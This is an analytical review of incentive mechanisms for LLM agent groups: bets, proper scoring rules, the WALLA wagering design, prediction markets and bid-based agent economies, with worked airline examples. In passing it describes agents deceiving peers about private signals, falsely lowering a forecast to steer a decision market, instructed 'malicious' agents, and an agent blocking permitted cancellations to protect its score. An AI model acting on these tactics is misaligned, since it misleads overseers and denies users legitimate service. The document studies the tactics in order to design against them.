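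An inducement may have the opposite of its intended effect. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026), agents made audit judgements while a partner pushed them towards a particular estimate. In all twelve settings, adding a career inducement moved their estimates less in that direction than adding a neutral message of the same length. The difference was significant in seven settings. Agents also described the situation as a threat more often when given the inducement. The inducement also praised the agent, which could explain the smaller movement in some settings.

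Most of these results make sense if incentives work as information about what the user wants. A bonus for correct answers adds no information to a request for correct answers, whereas payment for any answer suggests that the user does not want abstentions. If so, telling B to check the insurance field is a safer way to get that check than telling B it will lose points. This account does not explain why a threatened loss should have more effect than a promised gain.

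### Bet size as a measure of confidence

*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025), a small pilot, is the main experiment on bets as a confidence signal. Six models answered 100 questions in mathematics and logic. Three other models, Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max Thinking, read each question with a short description of each answering model and forecast whether that model would be right. The forecasters worked in four rounds of 25 questions and saw the results after each round.

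In one condition, the forecasters only answered yes or no. In the other, they also staked between 1 and 100,000 coins of an invented currency on each forecast, at even odds. They began with a million coins, could not stake more than their balance in any round and were told to maximise their final balance. With three runs per forecaster, each condition produced 5,400 forecasts.

Betting did not clearly improve the forecasts. Accuracy was 81.5% with bets and 79.1% without them, a difference that could be due to chance (p = .089). The betting runs improved by 12.0 points between the first and last rounds, compared with 2.9 points in the other runs, but they started 4.1 points lower.

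The size of the bets was more informative.

| Coins staked | Number of forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 98.8% |

Only two of the 170 largest bets were wrong, but those 170 made up just 3% of all forecasts. The two lowest categories, which cover more than half of the forecasts, hardly differ.

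Some of the pattern comes from the growing balance. In the first round, a forecaster had to spread a million coins over 150 forecasts, or at most 6,667 each on average. By the fourth round, the average balance was 4.3 million, enough for about 29,000 each. Accuracy in the betting runs rose from 75.3% to 87.2% over those rounds, so large bets would have been more accurate even if forecasters had placed them at random within each round. The growing balance can't explain a rate of 98.8%, but the 89.1% for the second-largest category is barely above the last round's average of 87.2%.

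The task was also easier than it sounds. Four of the answering models were right at least 90% of the time, and the other two were right 22% and 38% of the time. Always forecasting success for the four strong models and failure for the two weak ones would have been right 86.2% of the time, better than the overall result in either condition. A forecaster that knew which models were strong could therefore place accurate large bets without judging the individual question. In the airline example, this would be like knowing that A usually handles cancellations well, but not whether A has made a mistake with this one.

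The betting rule doesn't tie the amounts to particular probabilities either. To get the highest expected balance at even odds, a forecaster should stake the maximum on its surest forecasts and one coin on the rest. None of the forecasters consistently did this. In one first round, Qwen staked a single coin on every forecast, so its stakes didn't show which forecasts were more likely to be right. A system that compared B's 50 points with C's five would first need to know how each agent normally bets.

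Todasco compared bets only with yes-or-no answers, which can't express degrees of confidence. He did not include a plain request for a probability, which might have worked as well as a bet. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) includes a prompt of this kind, which shows a model its earlier answer and has it choose one of ten classes, from "No chance" for a probability below 10% to "Almost certain" for one above 90%.

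*Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites earlier work in which the confidence that language models stated was often too high, mostly between 80% and 100%, and usually a multiple of five. If B and C both report 95% on nearly every case, comparing their numbers won't settle a disagreement. A review cited in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that stated confidence is less reliable than the probabilities a model assigns internally to its words, though commercial services do not always reveal those probabilities.

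Changing the question can improve a model's confidence estimates without any betting. One method, described in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025), asks the model for several possible answers with a probability for each and takes the most probable as the final answer. *Hearsay or Fact?* reports that this brings stated confidence closer to actual accuracy. Asking for probabilities that add up to 100% also helped on several datasets, but it made one small model's estimates worse on hard mathematics.

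Betting may have one advantage over giving a separate percentage for each case, because a limited budget forces an agent to rank its judgements. If B can stake only 100 points over ten cases, it cannot bet heavily on all of them. But asking B to divide 100 points among the cases according to its confidence would impose the same limit without the risk of losing points. To find out whether that risk matters, an experiment would have to compare bets with both this division and a plain request for probabilities, on the same cases.

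The pilot also differs from deliberation because its forecasters bet on other models' answers, while B and C would bet on their own proposals. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) suggests that this difference matters. Models in that study rated the same answers presented either as their own or as the user's, and they were overconfident in the ones presented as their own.

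### Bets that rise during an argument

Arguing can also make an agent more confident. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), models bet on their own victory at the opening, rebuttal and closing stages of a debate. The table gives the average opening and closing bets of five models, each based on 11 to 13 observations.

| Model | Opening bet | Closing bet |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 71.7 | 83.3 |
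| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.3 | 82.7 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 74.6 | 80.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 79.1 | 86.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65.4 | 64.0 |

When one side must win, the two sides' chances add up to 100%, so well-calibrated bets would average 50. These models started well above that, and four of the five became more confident as the debate went on. The models are old and the samples small, but the result is a reason to collect stakes before the critique begins. If A and B both raise their bets after an argument, the increases can't both be evidence that they are right.

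A later change to a stake may still be useful when it follows a check. If B lowers its stake after finding an insurance payment in the booking record, the others can look at the same payment, which gives them a better reason to change their minds than the size of B's stake.

### Influence without motivation

Stakes can give more accurate agents more influence even if they have no effect on how any agent behaves. Suppose agent B is right on 80% of cases and agent C on 60%. Each starts with 100 points, and the software adds five for every correct judgement and subtracts five for every wrong one. After 20 cases, B's expected total is 160 points and C's is 120. If the points serve as voting weights, B's share of the vote has grown from 50% to about 57%, even if the points never appear in either agent's input.

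Twenty cases are too few to rely on. If the two agents' errors are independent, C will have at least as many points as B about one time in ten. The gain also depends on lasting differences between the agents. Three copies of one model with slightly different instructions may have none, and then their points mostly reflect luck. Even in Kohli's panel of nine different models, weighting votes by past accuracy barely helped.

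When agents choose their own stakes, their balances depend on how they bet as well as how often they are right. In the pilot, one Mistral run was right 76.8% of the time and finished with 6.7 million coins, while another was right 82.3% of the time and finished with 4.8 million. The less accurate run had staked more or placed its large bets better. Giving that run more influence makes sense if the system needs agents that know when they are right, but not if every judgement counts equally.

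### Designing the loss

A designer who adds a stake has to decide who bears the loss. Losing points does not change the model's parameters, so B learns nothing from the loss unless the software puts the result into its context. An operator who loses money can choose a better model, add a check or withdraw the agent. Real money is therefore more useful as an incentive for the people who run the agent than for the agent itself.

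Points can still shape decisions if B has instructions to maximise its score, but they have to cover every kind of mistake. If B loses 50 points for approving a forbidden cancellation and nothing for blocking a permitted one, it does best by blocking everything. Suppose B also loses 10 points for blocking a permitted cancellation, and let p be the probability that the policy permits a given cancellation. The expected loss is then 50(1 − p) for approving and 10p for blocking, so B should approve only when p is above 50/60, or about 83%.

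Deferring needs a penalty as well. If B always loses five points for passing the case to a person, it should defer when p is between 50% and 90%. By the strict definition, this penalty isn't a stake, because B loses the points whatever the answer turns out to be. The bargaining game suggests that reasoning models can respond to explicit penalties, but the airline would still have to test whether B estimates p well enough to use them.

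What carries over from one task to the next matters just as much. An operator who can restart B under a new name with a fresh 100 points can erase its losses. After an update to its underlying model, B keeps a balance that the old model earned. The software should also enforce the spending limit itself, because Todasco found that forecasters had slightly exceeded their balance in three of the nine betting runs.

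Finally, someone has to establish whether B was right. If the majority's verdict decides this, B loses its stake whenever A and C reject a correct objection. A language model judge may be little better, since the one in Im's study missed nearly all the confirmed breaches. The booking record and the written policy are a better basis, provided someone checks them even when no cancellation took place. Otherwise B could protect its balance by blocking cancellations, because nobody would review them.

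## Wagers and markets that set each agent's weight

Suppose the airline audits every disputed cancellation, including those that B blocked. Each agent forecasts the probability that the auditor will find a breach of policy, and the software later compares the forecasts with the findings. Weighting agents by their stakes makes sense only if premise 4 holds, so that agents tend to stake more when they are right. Whether they do depends partly on how the software calculates gains and losses.

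### Scoring a forecast

An obvious scoring rule, which gives an agent points equal to the probability it assigned to what happened, rewards exaggeration. Suppose B believes a breach is 70% likely. It can expect 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 points if it reports 0.7, but 0.70 points if it reports that a breach is certain.

Under a proper scoring rule, an agent gets its best expected score by reporting what it believes. The rule is strictly proper if every other report does worse. The best-known example is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in a weather research journal in 1950. One version sums the squared differences between the forecast and the outcome over all possible outcomes, then subtracts the total from 1. On a yes-or-no question, an agent that gave probability p to the correct answer scores 1 − 2(1 − p)². An agent that believes an answer has a 0.7 probability of being correct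 expects 0.58 points if it reports 0.7 and 0.40 if it reports 1. In general, an agent that believes q but reports p loses an average of 2(p − q)² points compared with reporting q.

If B is penalized for a bad Brier score, it already has a stake but cannot choose its size. A wager lets B risk more on some cases than on others.

### The all-or-nothing bet

In a wagering mechanism, each agent submits a forecast and a wager, and the software uses the wagers as weights when it averages the forecasts. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, start from a standard design called the weighted-score wagering mechanism. An agent that wagers w and scores s receives

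w × (s − the average score of all agents, weighted by their wagers).

The gains and losses add up to zero, so the operator pays nothing.

B's own score counts towards the average, so doubling its wager does not double its expected payout. But if B expects to outscore the others, a larger wager still raises its expected payout. Suppose A and C have wagered one point each, and B expects to outscore them by 0.18. Its expected payout is 0.12 if it wagers 1 point, 0.30 if it wagers 10 and 0.35 if it wagers 100. B should therefore wager as much as the rules allow, even if it expects to outscore them by only 0.01. If it expects to score lower than they do, it should wager nothing.

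The size of the wager then shows only whether B expects to beat the others, not by how much. The even-odds bets in Todasco's pilot had a similar flaw. Luo and colleagues also point out that honest forecasts are guaranteed to earn the highest reward only if agents would not change their minds after seeing one another's reports. That condition conflicts with the purpose of deliberation, which is to let agents change their minds in response to one another.

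### A wager proportional to the expected advantage

Luo and colleagues call their own design WALLA, for advantage-aligned wagering mechanisms for LLM aggregation. It compares an agent's score only with the scores of the others, and it charges extra for large wagers. The payout is

w × (s − b − c₃w),

where b is a baseline that depends only on the other agents' forecasts and wagers, and c₃ is a positive number that the designer picks.

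B cannot influence b, so whatever it wagers, it does best by maximising its own expected score. Under a proper scoring rule, that means reporting its true belief. This holds even if B formed the belief after reading the others' forecasts.

To find the best wager, let A* be the amount by which B expects s to exceed b. The expected payout is A*w − c₃w². It rises at first and then falls, because the charge grows with the square of the wager. The slope, A* − 2c₃w, is zero at

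w = A* / (2c₃).

If A* is zero or negative, the best wager is zero. A larger expected advantage now leads to a proportionally larger wager.

Suppose c₃ is 0.1, B puts the probability of a breach at 0.9, and its peers put it at 0.6. The table gives the Brier scores.

| | Auditor finds a breach | Auditor finds none | Average, if B's 0.9 is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's score | 0.98 | −0.62 | 0.82 |
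| Peers' score | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.64 |

B expects an advantage of 0.18 and wagers 0.18/0.2 = 0.9. It gains 0.189 points if the auditor finds a breach and loses 0.891 if not, so it gains 0.081 on average if its belief is accurate.

If an agent that believes 0.6 faces peers at 0.9 and does not revise its belief, it expects a score of 0.52 for itself and 0.34 for its peers. The expected advantage is again 0.18, so the agent also wagers 0.9. In a group of two with A at 0.6 and B at 0.9, the wagers are equal and the weighted forecast is 0.75, the same as the plain average.

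Without further learning, then, the wager measures how far an agent disagrees with its peers, but not which side knows more. An agent can correct this by revising its forecast in light of its peers' reports. If A moves from 0.6 to 0.85 after reading B's forecast, its expected advantage drops to 0.005 and its wager to 0.025. An agent can also learn from past payouts. If auditors find a breach in 90% of such cases, B gains 0.081 per case on average and A loses 0.243, which should teach A to stop betting on them.

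Overconfidence has a similar effect. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that, on 300 real prediction-market questions, even the best-calibrated model, Claude Opus 4.5, had an average gap of 12 points between confidence and accuracy. If B believes 0.9 but the true rate is 0.78, its real advantage over peers at 0.6 is only 0.036, and the right wager is 0.18. Wagering 0.9 turns B's small expected gain into an expected loss of about 0.05.

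The baseline also matters. WALLA I uses the average of the other agents' scores. Suppose A forecasts 0.8 and C forecasts 0.2, with equal wagers. Their scores average 0.32 whatever the auditor finds. If B knows nothing and forecasts 0.5, it scores 0.50 either way, so it can wager 0.9 and collect 0.081 points without risk. It also receives weight in the group's forecast just for choosing the midpoint. WALLA II prevents this by averaging the other agents' forecasts and then scoring that average. Here the average is 0.5, the same as B's forecast, so B gains nothing. The drawback is that one agent's better forecast can sometimes raise a rival's expected payout.

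Both versions can require a subsidy, since the payouts no longer add up to zero. Luo and colleagues prove an upper limit on the subsidy that does not grow with the number of agents. In this example the limit is 10 points per question. A larger c₃ would lower the limit but would also shrink every wager. The subsidy matters mainly when agents wager money rather than invented points.

### Learning when to bet

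An agent cannot easily calculate its best wager, because it would have to predict how well the others will do. Luo and colleagues therefore use a small separate network, rather than the language model, to set the wager. The network's input is the language model's hidden state, which is the list of numbers in its last layer after it has read the question. Each agent trains its own wager network and leaves its language model unchanged. The language model gets no information about the wagers, so any aversion it might have to losing does not affect them.

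After each question, the agent can work out from its own payout what it should have wagered, without seeing the other agents' forecasts, scores or wagers. Suppose B wagers 0.9 and loses 0.891. Dividing the loss by the wager gives −0.99, and adding back the charge of 0.09 gives −0.90, which is B's score minus its peers'. Because this is negative, B's best wager would have been zero. Training moves the network's output towards these hindsight wagers, so the network can learn which hidden states tend to go with an advantage.

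Luo and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, two of them specialised in medicine. They compared WALLA with seven other methods. One weighted the models equally, one by the confidence of their forecasts, and one by how predictable each model found the input text. Three used a central router to choose models for each question. The seventh, stacked generalisation, trained a central network on the hidden states of all the models, so it had more information than any participant in WALLA. The table gives accuracy in percent, and its WALLA results are for WALLA I.

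| Test | Equal weights | Weights from confidence | WALLA | Central network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical questions, four copies of a model, one with the relevant abstract | 71.7 | 79.2 | 87.0 | 87.8 |
| Biomedical questions, four models, one with the relevant abstract and one with an irrelevant one | 74.6 | 71.4 | 81.2 | 84.4 |
| Medical exam questions, four models | 76.5 | 74.4 | 81.2 | 82.7 |
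| General exam questions, four models | 85.2 | 86.6 | 86.8 | 87.1 |
| School science, four models | 87.4 | 89.2 | 89.9 | 90.4 |

WALLA helped most when one copy had information that the others lacked. On its own, a copy with the abstract was right 87.6% of the time, and a copy without it 63.1%. WALLA was right 87.0% of the time, so the wagers nearly always identified the copy with the abstract, but the other three copies added nothing to its accuracy. An operator who already knows which agent has the document can ask that agent alone. Wagers are more useful when nobody knows whose document is relevant, as in the second row, where WALLA beat equal weights by 6.6 points.

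When all the models had the same information, WALLA was 1.4 points more accurate than the best single model on the medical exam and about half a point less accurate on the other two tests. It still identified roughly which models to trust without a central trainer, which matters if the models belong to different companies that won't share their internals.

Another test used invented forecasting questions in which evidence should make an agent less sure. The starting probability was 10% or 90%, and the evidence often moved the right answer closer to 50%. Weighting by confidence then favours the agents that have not seen the evidence. With four copies of a model, the group's forecast was off by an average of 44.0 points with confidence weights, 33.0 with equal weights and 8.7 with WALLA.

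WALLA's error on these questions grew to 24.0 points with twelve copies, while the central network's rose only to 7.9. The informed copy still received the largest wager every time. WALLA's error probably grew because the eleven uninformed copies each wagered a little, and the small wagers added up.

The models' confidence was sometimes a better guide than their wagers to which model had the best forecast. Luo and colleagues measured how well each method's weights ranked the four models on individual questions, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 100 a perfect ranking. Confidence scored 43.6 on the medical exam and 63.2 on the general exam, compared with 24.2 and 45.1 for WALLA. Weighting by confidence still gave less accurate answers on both exams, because a weak model that is confidently wrong can receive a very large weight.

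The agents also bet too much. Any agent can guarantee a payout of zero by wagering nothing, yet all four models had negative average payouts on the general exam, and two of those averages were clearly below zero. The training method may be partly responsible, since it pushes wagers towards zero only gently, which Luo and colleagues say encourages agents to keep participating.

Calibration, which adjusts a model's probabilities to match how often it is right, improved several results. In the test with a relevant and an irrelevant abstract, it raised WALLA's accuracy from 81.2% to 87.2%, above the central network's 84.4%. Crediting the wagers alone would be unfair, though, because the calibration used additional training.

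These results support premise 4 for trained wagers on questions similar to the training questions. An agent available only through a commercial service usually does not expose its hidden states, and Luo and colleagues leave to future work whether such an agent could learn to wager from examples in its prompt.

### Betting against a price

WALLA's agents submit their forecasts and wagers once, without seeing anyone else's. In a prediction market, agents trade in turn, and each sees a price that reflects the earlier trades. An agent that forecasts 0.6 and sees a price of 0.9 can reconsider before it bets.

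With only a few agents, there may be nobody willing to take the other side of a trade, so a program called an automated market maker does it. It sells one kind of share that pays 1 point if the auditor finds a breach, and another that pays 1 point if the auditor does not. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) describes the usual pricing method, the logarithmic market scoring rule. If the program has sold x shares of one kind and y of the other, it calculates

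C = b × ln(e^(x/b) + e^(y/b)).

A trade costs the amount by which it raises C. The price of a breach share is e^(x/b) / (e^(x/b) + e^(y/b)), which serves as the group's probability of a breach. Here b sets how much money agents need to move the price, and is not WALLA's baseline.

Suppose b = 100, the price is 0.5, and B wants to raise it to 0.7. B has to buy about 85 shares for about 51 points. If the auditor finds a breach, the shares pay 85 points and B gains 34. Otherwise, B loses the 51 points. Raising the price by another 0.2, to 0.9, costs about 110 points, so overturning or extending a strong consensus takes many more points than shifting an undecided market.

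B's profit of 34 equals 100 × ln(0.7/0.5), and its loss of 51 equals 100 × ln(0.5/0.3), so the market scores B by how much it improved or worsened the existing forecast. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) describes market scoring rules this way, with experts changing a shared forecast one after another. The logarithmic score is strictly proper, so if B believes the probability is 0.7, it maximizes its expected profit by moving the forecast to 0.7. Its expected profit is 8.2 points at 0.7, 6.1 at 0.6 and 5.4 at 0.8. If the forecast starts at 0.5, the operator can lose at most 100 × ln 2, or about 69 points, on the question.

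A price shows what an agent believes but not why. If B discovers the missing insurance and buys shares, A and C see the price rise without seeing the booking record, so they have to infer that B knows something.

In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) tested how well language models make this kind of inference. Three agents traded in a logarithmic market, using private signals that together determined the answer. In theory, sophisticated traders would always reach it. Across 1,772 markets, the median price of the correct outcome was close to 1 in the two easiest settings and 0.73 in the third. In the fourth and hardest, where agents had to reason about what others knew about what others knew, the median was 0.5, no better than chance. Frontier models from April 2026 did better in the first three settings. In the hardest, they were less often confidently wrong, but their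 prices mostly stayed near 0.5.

Prices did not become more accurate with longer trading, with public messages, or when agents were told which factors had helped in earlier markets. Being told this is a much weaker form of learning than WALLA's, which trains a network on each agent's own payouts, so the results do not contradict each other. They suggest that adding a summary of past results to an agent's prompt may not be enough.

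Betting may conflict with critique. In 99% of the markets, the agents' public messages were on average shorter than their private notes and differed from them in content. Telling agents about earlier results also increased outright deception about their signals. An agent can profit from private information only until the price reflects it, so a market gives B a reason to trade on the missing insurance before mentioning it. However, the experiment does not show that the stakes caused the secrecy, because it had no comparison without trading, and Galanis found that instructing agents to act strategically made no difference to how much they revealed.

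### Ten traders with the same mistakes

Markets also depend on traders making different errors. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) ran markets with ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The questions were about common misconceptions, and the copies traded for three rounds on each one, choosing between a true and a false answer. Each copy started with $100 and carried its balance from one question to the next over 50 questions, so the more successful traders gained influence.

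Each agent gave an answer and a confidence, and the software decided how much to bet. It bought shares only if the confidence was above the current price, and spent a fraction of the agent's money equal to the difference. For an agent with $100 and a confidence of 0.95, it would spend $45 at a price of 0.5, raising the price to 0.68. For a second agent with the same answer, confidence and balance, it would then spend $27, raising the price to 0.76. The printed prompts told agents the prices but did not mention their balances, so this tested stakes as a record of confidence and past success, but not whether a possible loss changes behaviour.

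The stakes were a poor record of confidence because the agents nearly always reported a confidence between 0.9 and 1.0, whether or not they were right. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, so ten agents gave about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. Markets with 5, 10, 20 and 40 agents were right 66.0% to 69.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent.

Begin and colleagues say that the ten-agent market, at 67.6%, "fails to match" the single agent. The gap is within the margin of error, and two other sets of markets with ten honest agents scored 68.0% and 70.4%. Their results also list 67.6% as the score of a market with nine honest agents and one malicious one. The evidence shows that ten agents did no better than one, but not that they did worse.

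Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation to preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour responses that raters preferred. In the Tulu 3 family, it raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 for the smaller model and from 0.47 to 0.75 for the larger one. But these correlations are between copies of one model, so they partly measure how consistently the model repeats itself. The larger model's accuracy also rose, from 67.9% to 78.1%. These comparisons do not show that preference optimisation makes different models err alike.

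Mixing models did lower the correlation, which averaged 0.40 between different model families, close to the figure for Kohli's panel. Giving copies different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered their correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. This is better evidence for role prompts than the earlier discussions offered, although the rise in accuracy from 70.4% to 73.2% could be due to chance.

The market scored lower than debate when most agents were honest and higher when most were malicious, meaning instructed to support the wrong answer. With nine honest agents and one malicious one, debate scored 74.0% and the market 67.6%. With one honest agent and nine malicious ones, debate scored 44.0% and the market 59.6%. Agents in a market share only prices, so they don't spread false arguments as they can in a debate.

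In a variant, the software skipped the malicious agents' bets whenever the price of the true answer passed a threshold, and accuracy with nine such agents rose to 75.2%. Only software with the answer key can apply this rule. Begin and colleagues call the effect self-deterrence, but the agents did not decide to hold back.

### Market making without a stake

A system can also use the language of markets without any betting. Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, used two copies of a model. One, the "market maker", gave an answer with a probability. The other, the "trader", wrote an argument meant to move that probability as far as possible, and the market maker then answered again. They repeated this until the market maker's last three probabilities were within 0.2 of one another or it had given ten answers. Neither copy staked or received anything, so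 the procedure is a form of critique.

Gho and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 10% over single-shot answers, which are the market maker's own first answers. The 10% is the average gain for the Qwen models on a test of judgements about justice. The GPT and Llama models became slightly less accurate on the same test. Across all five tests, results for individual models ranged from a loss of 3.5 points to a gain of 20.1 points.

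A single-shot answer is a weak comparison for a procedure that may take ten answers and nine arguments, because repeated reconsideration by one agent, or a vote among independent answers, might have produced some of the same gain. Gho and colleagues also report up to 8% higher accuracy than debate, but add that debate improved more over its own starting point in some configurations. These results don't test premise 4, since there were no stakes that could carry information.

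### Outcomes that come late or never

Every mechanism with real stakes needs an outcome to settle them. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that prediction-market questions suit experiments because the answer arrives on a known date and an outside source records it, so no language model has to judge. The paper also argues that Brier scores measure accuracy better than trading profits, because profits also depend on bet size, timing and appetite for risk.

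Agents' actions rarely have such a clear result. If a customer disputes a charge after a refusal, the refusal may have been wrong, or she may have been angry about a long wait. If several agents shaped the reply, the dispute does not show whose forecast was wrong. The airline would do better to have the agents forecast something narrower, such as whether an auditor will find that the policy permitted the cancellation.

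The answer also has to arrive in time to affect later weights. If audits take a month, agents may handle thousands of cases before their weights reflect the results, and their staked points stay locked up until then. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) examines this delay with ten GPT-5.2 agents. In pilot runs, agents told to avoid risk put most or all of their money into other investments, and the main experiment left them out. Questions that take a long time to resolve may therefore attract few bets from the most cautious agents.

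Rejecting an action can make it impossible to check a forecast about it. If the airline refuses a cancellation, an auditor can still compare the request with the policy. But if an agent forecasts that a code change will crash a live system and the operator rejects the change, nobody finds out whether it would have crashed. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) notes that an ordinary proper scoring rule no longer ensures honest reports when the decision determines which outcome anyone sees.

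An agent could exploit this by lying. Suppose the airline can offer a stranded customer a new flight or a voucher, and will choose whichever is more likely to satisfy her. The current forecasts are 0.8 for the flight and 0.2 for the voucher, but B knows that the true probabilities are 0.8 and 0.7. If B reports both honestly, the airline offers the flight, and B earns nothing because that forecast was already right. If B falsely lowers the flight to 0.1, the airline offers the voucher. B then earns an average of 2 × (0.7 − 0.2)² = 0.5 points for improving the voucher forecast, and nobody tests its false claim about the flight. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) points out that always choosing the option with the best forecast can fail in this way under any scoring rule.

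A decision market can restore the incentive to forecast honestly by choosing partly at random. Every action must have some chance of going ahead, and the payments must offset the differences in those chances. If the airline picks the less promising offer one time in a hundred, it multiplies the score by 100 when it does. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) uses this kind of randomness to keep forecasts reliable while agents learn. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) explain in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* that making bad choices rarer also makes the payments more erratic and increases the operator's largest possible loss.

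Random choice may be acceptable for vouchers, but it is poorly suited to critical actions. To keep the agents forecasting honestly, an operator would sometimes have to release a code change that they expect to crash the system.

Wang and Pfeiffer propose instead to score agents against a proxy, meaning evidence that is available whatever the decision. For example, the operator could hide its own test result for the code change and have the agents forecast it. The operator can then always choose the action that looks best. In Wang and Pfeiffer's simulations, agents learned to perform about as well as a model with all the agents' information. The simulated signals were independent given the true outcome, which is a strong assumption for language models that share blind spots.

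Another agent's judgement can also serve as the proxy. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market that may end after any report and rewards most agents according to how close they come to the final forecast. They argue that a later agent has seen more information and can reasonably stand in for the truth. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) casts doubt on whether ordinary markets would work if they settled on their own final price, because nothing outside the market would anchor that price. If the agents are copies of one model, the last agent may also overlook the insurance rule, and the software would then reward A and C for agreeing with it and take points from B for being right.

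An airline can avoid most of these difficulties by asking the agents about facts that do not depend on its decision, then checking those facts in a random sample of cases, including refusals. As long as the agents' forecasts do not affect which cases are sampled, honest forecasts still earn the best expected score, though a smaller sample gives the agents less to learn from.

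## Bids and deposits that buy the right to act

A wager on a forecast changes how much an agent's opinion counts, but not who acts. Agents can also stake something on the action itself, either by paying for the right to take the next step (a bid) or by leaving a deposit that they forfeit if someone shows that the step was wrong. For these stakes, premise 4 is that agents bid more, or post deposits more readily, when they are about to do the right thing.

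### Paying the previous agent for control

In the 1990s, Eric Baum built a program called the Hayek machine, in which simple rules owned wealth and competed to act. He named it after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices convey knowledge no central planner could collect. *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to language model agents. The agents all run on the same model but have different prompts. Each agent has one prompt that specifies when it is eligible to act, another that specifies what to do, a fixed bid and a balance.

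At every step, the eligible agent with the highest bid acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. The first agent pays the system, called the house. When the task ends, the last agent to act collects the reward.

Suppose A bids 5 and looks up the booking record. B then bids 7 and refuses the cancellation, and the airline pays B a reward of 10 for the correct outcome. A pays 5 and receives 7 from B, so it gains 2. B pays 7 and receives 10, so it gains 3. A profits without receiving any of the reward because it left the case in a state that B would pay to take over. If B's action were wrong and brought no reward, B would lose 7 and A would still gain 2. A's income would fall only later, once agents like B had lost too much money to keep paying for its work.

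Between tasks, the software charges every agent rent and removes the bankrupt ones. A language model writes the replacements, either by varying the prompts of a rich agent or by correcting those of a failed one. A new agent bids slightly more than the highest competing bid at the first step where it is eligible, so it wins and the system has to try it once. Its bid never changes afterwards.

This rule pushes bids towards the value of acting. If taking over from A is worth 10 on average, a newcomer can bid 7.1 and profit, and another can then outbid it at 7.2. An agent that bids 11 loses 1 on average each time and eventually goes bankrupt. As the bids after A's step approach 10, A's step also becomes more valuable, and agents start to compete for it. Qi and colleagues prove that surviving bids settle just below the value of acting, provided that situations recur, payoffs stay stable and good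 newcomers keep arriving. The language models don't have to estimate this value, and the system worked less well when Qi and colleagues let them choose their own bids.

At test time, the software keeps the trained agents and their bids but stops all payments. If B's bid is 7 and C's is 6, B acts whenever both are eligible, however strong C's case is. The bids now set a fixed order of priority, and B loses nothing if it wrongly cancels an action. The stakes have their effect earlier, during training, when they help select which prompts survive.

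### Five tests and a missing comparison

Qi and colleagues tested the system on five tasks, using agents that were each restricted in their tools, role or output length. An unrestricted agent could attempt the whole task alone.

| Task | Economy of Minds | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B | 57.0% best, 43.9% mean | 51.9%, one unrestricted agent |
| Financial research | 60% | 45%, one unrestricted agent; 50%, debate |
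| Scientific research | 20.0% best, 8.5% mean | 5.0% best, 1.8% mean, unrestricted agents that share experience |
| Chip design (lower is better) | 39.3 | 43.1, one unrestricted agent |
| Cost of moving data between clouds (lower is better) | 673 mean, 657 best | 930, an evolutionary coding agent |

The abstract's claim that the system outperforms stronger single agents is weakest in mathematics. The main results give 57.0%, but the breakdown of the system's parts lists this as the best run and gives a mean of 43.9%, well below the unrestricted agent's 51.9%. That agent's score was officially reported, so it may come from different test conditions. It is also unclear what the mean covers. In the science test, it covers versions of the population saved during training. If the same is true in mathematics, the mean includes early, weak populations, and 57.0% may be closer to what the finished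 system can do.

The lead over debate on the financial test was only two tasks out of 20. The agents had also adapted to 30 training tasks, while the debating agents had no comparable way to improve their prompts. In a separate analysis of the same test, the full system averaged 52.5%, with a best run of 65.0%.

That analysis also shows that the bidding itself contributed little. Removing the auction lowered the mean by 4.5 points to 48.0%, while removing the step that corrects the prompts of failed agents lowered it to 26.0%, and removing the step that copies successful agents lowered it to 33.5%. Most of the improvement seems to come from rewriting prompts in response to results. Wealth guides that rewriting, but a simpler record of which agents took part in successful runs might guide it equally well.

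The cloud task provides better evidence that the process does more than repeat attempts. When the agents repeated their work for as many episodes without the population evolving, the best cost was 999. But this comparison also doesn't show whether the agents needed to pay one another. Testing that would require two systems with the same prompt rewriting, one assigning credit by payments and the other by ordinary scores.

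### Auctions in which nobody pays

Some selection rules are called auctions although the winner risks nothing. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (Alazraki, Shen and colleagues, 2026), each agent's bid is a short plan for the task. The software estimates the plan's cost from its length and the model's price, and estimates its value partly from the other agents' assessments. The plan with the lowest cost minus value wins provisionally. Cheaper agents may then improve their plans using a memory of earlier bids. The software then picks the final winner, and that agent carries out its plan.

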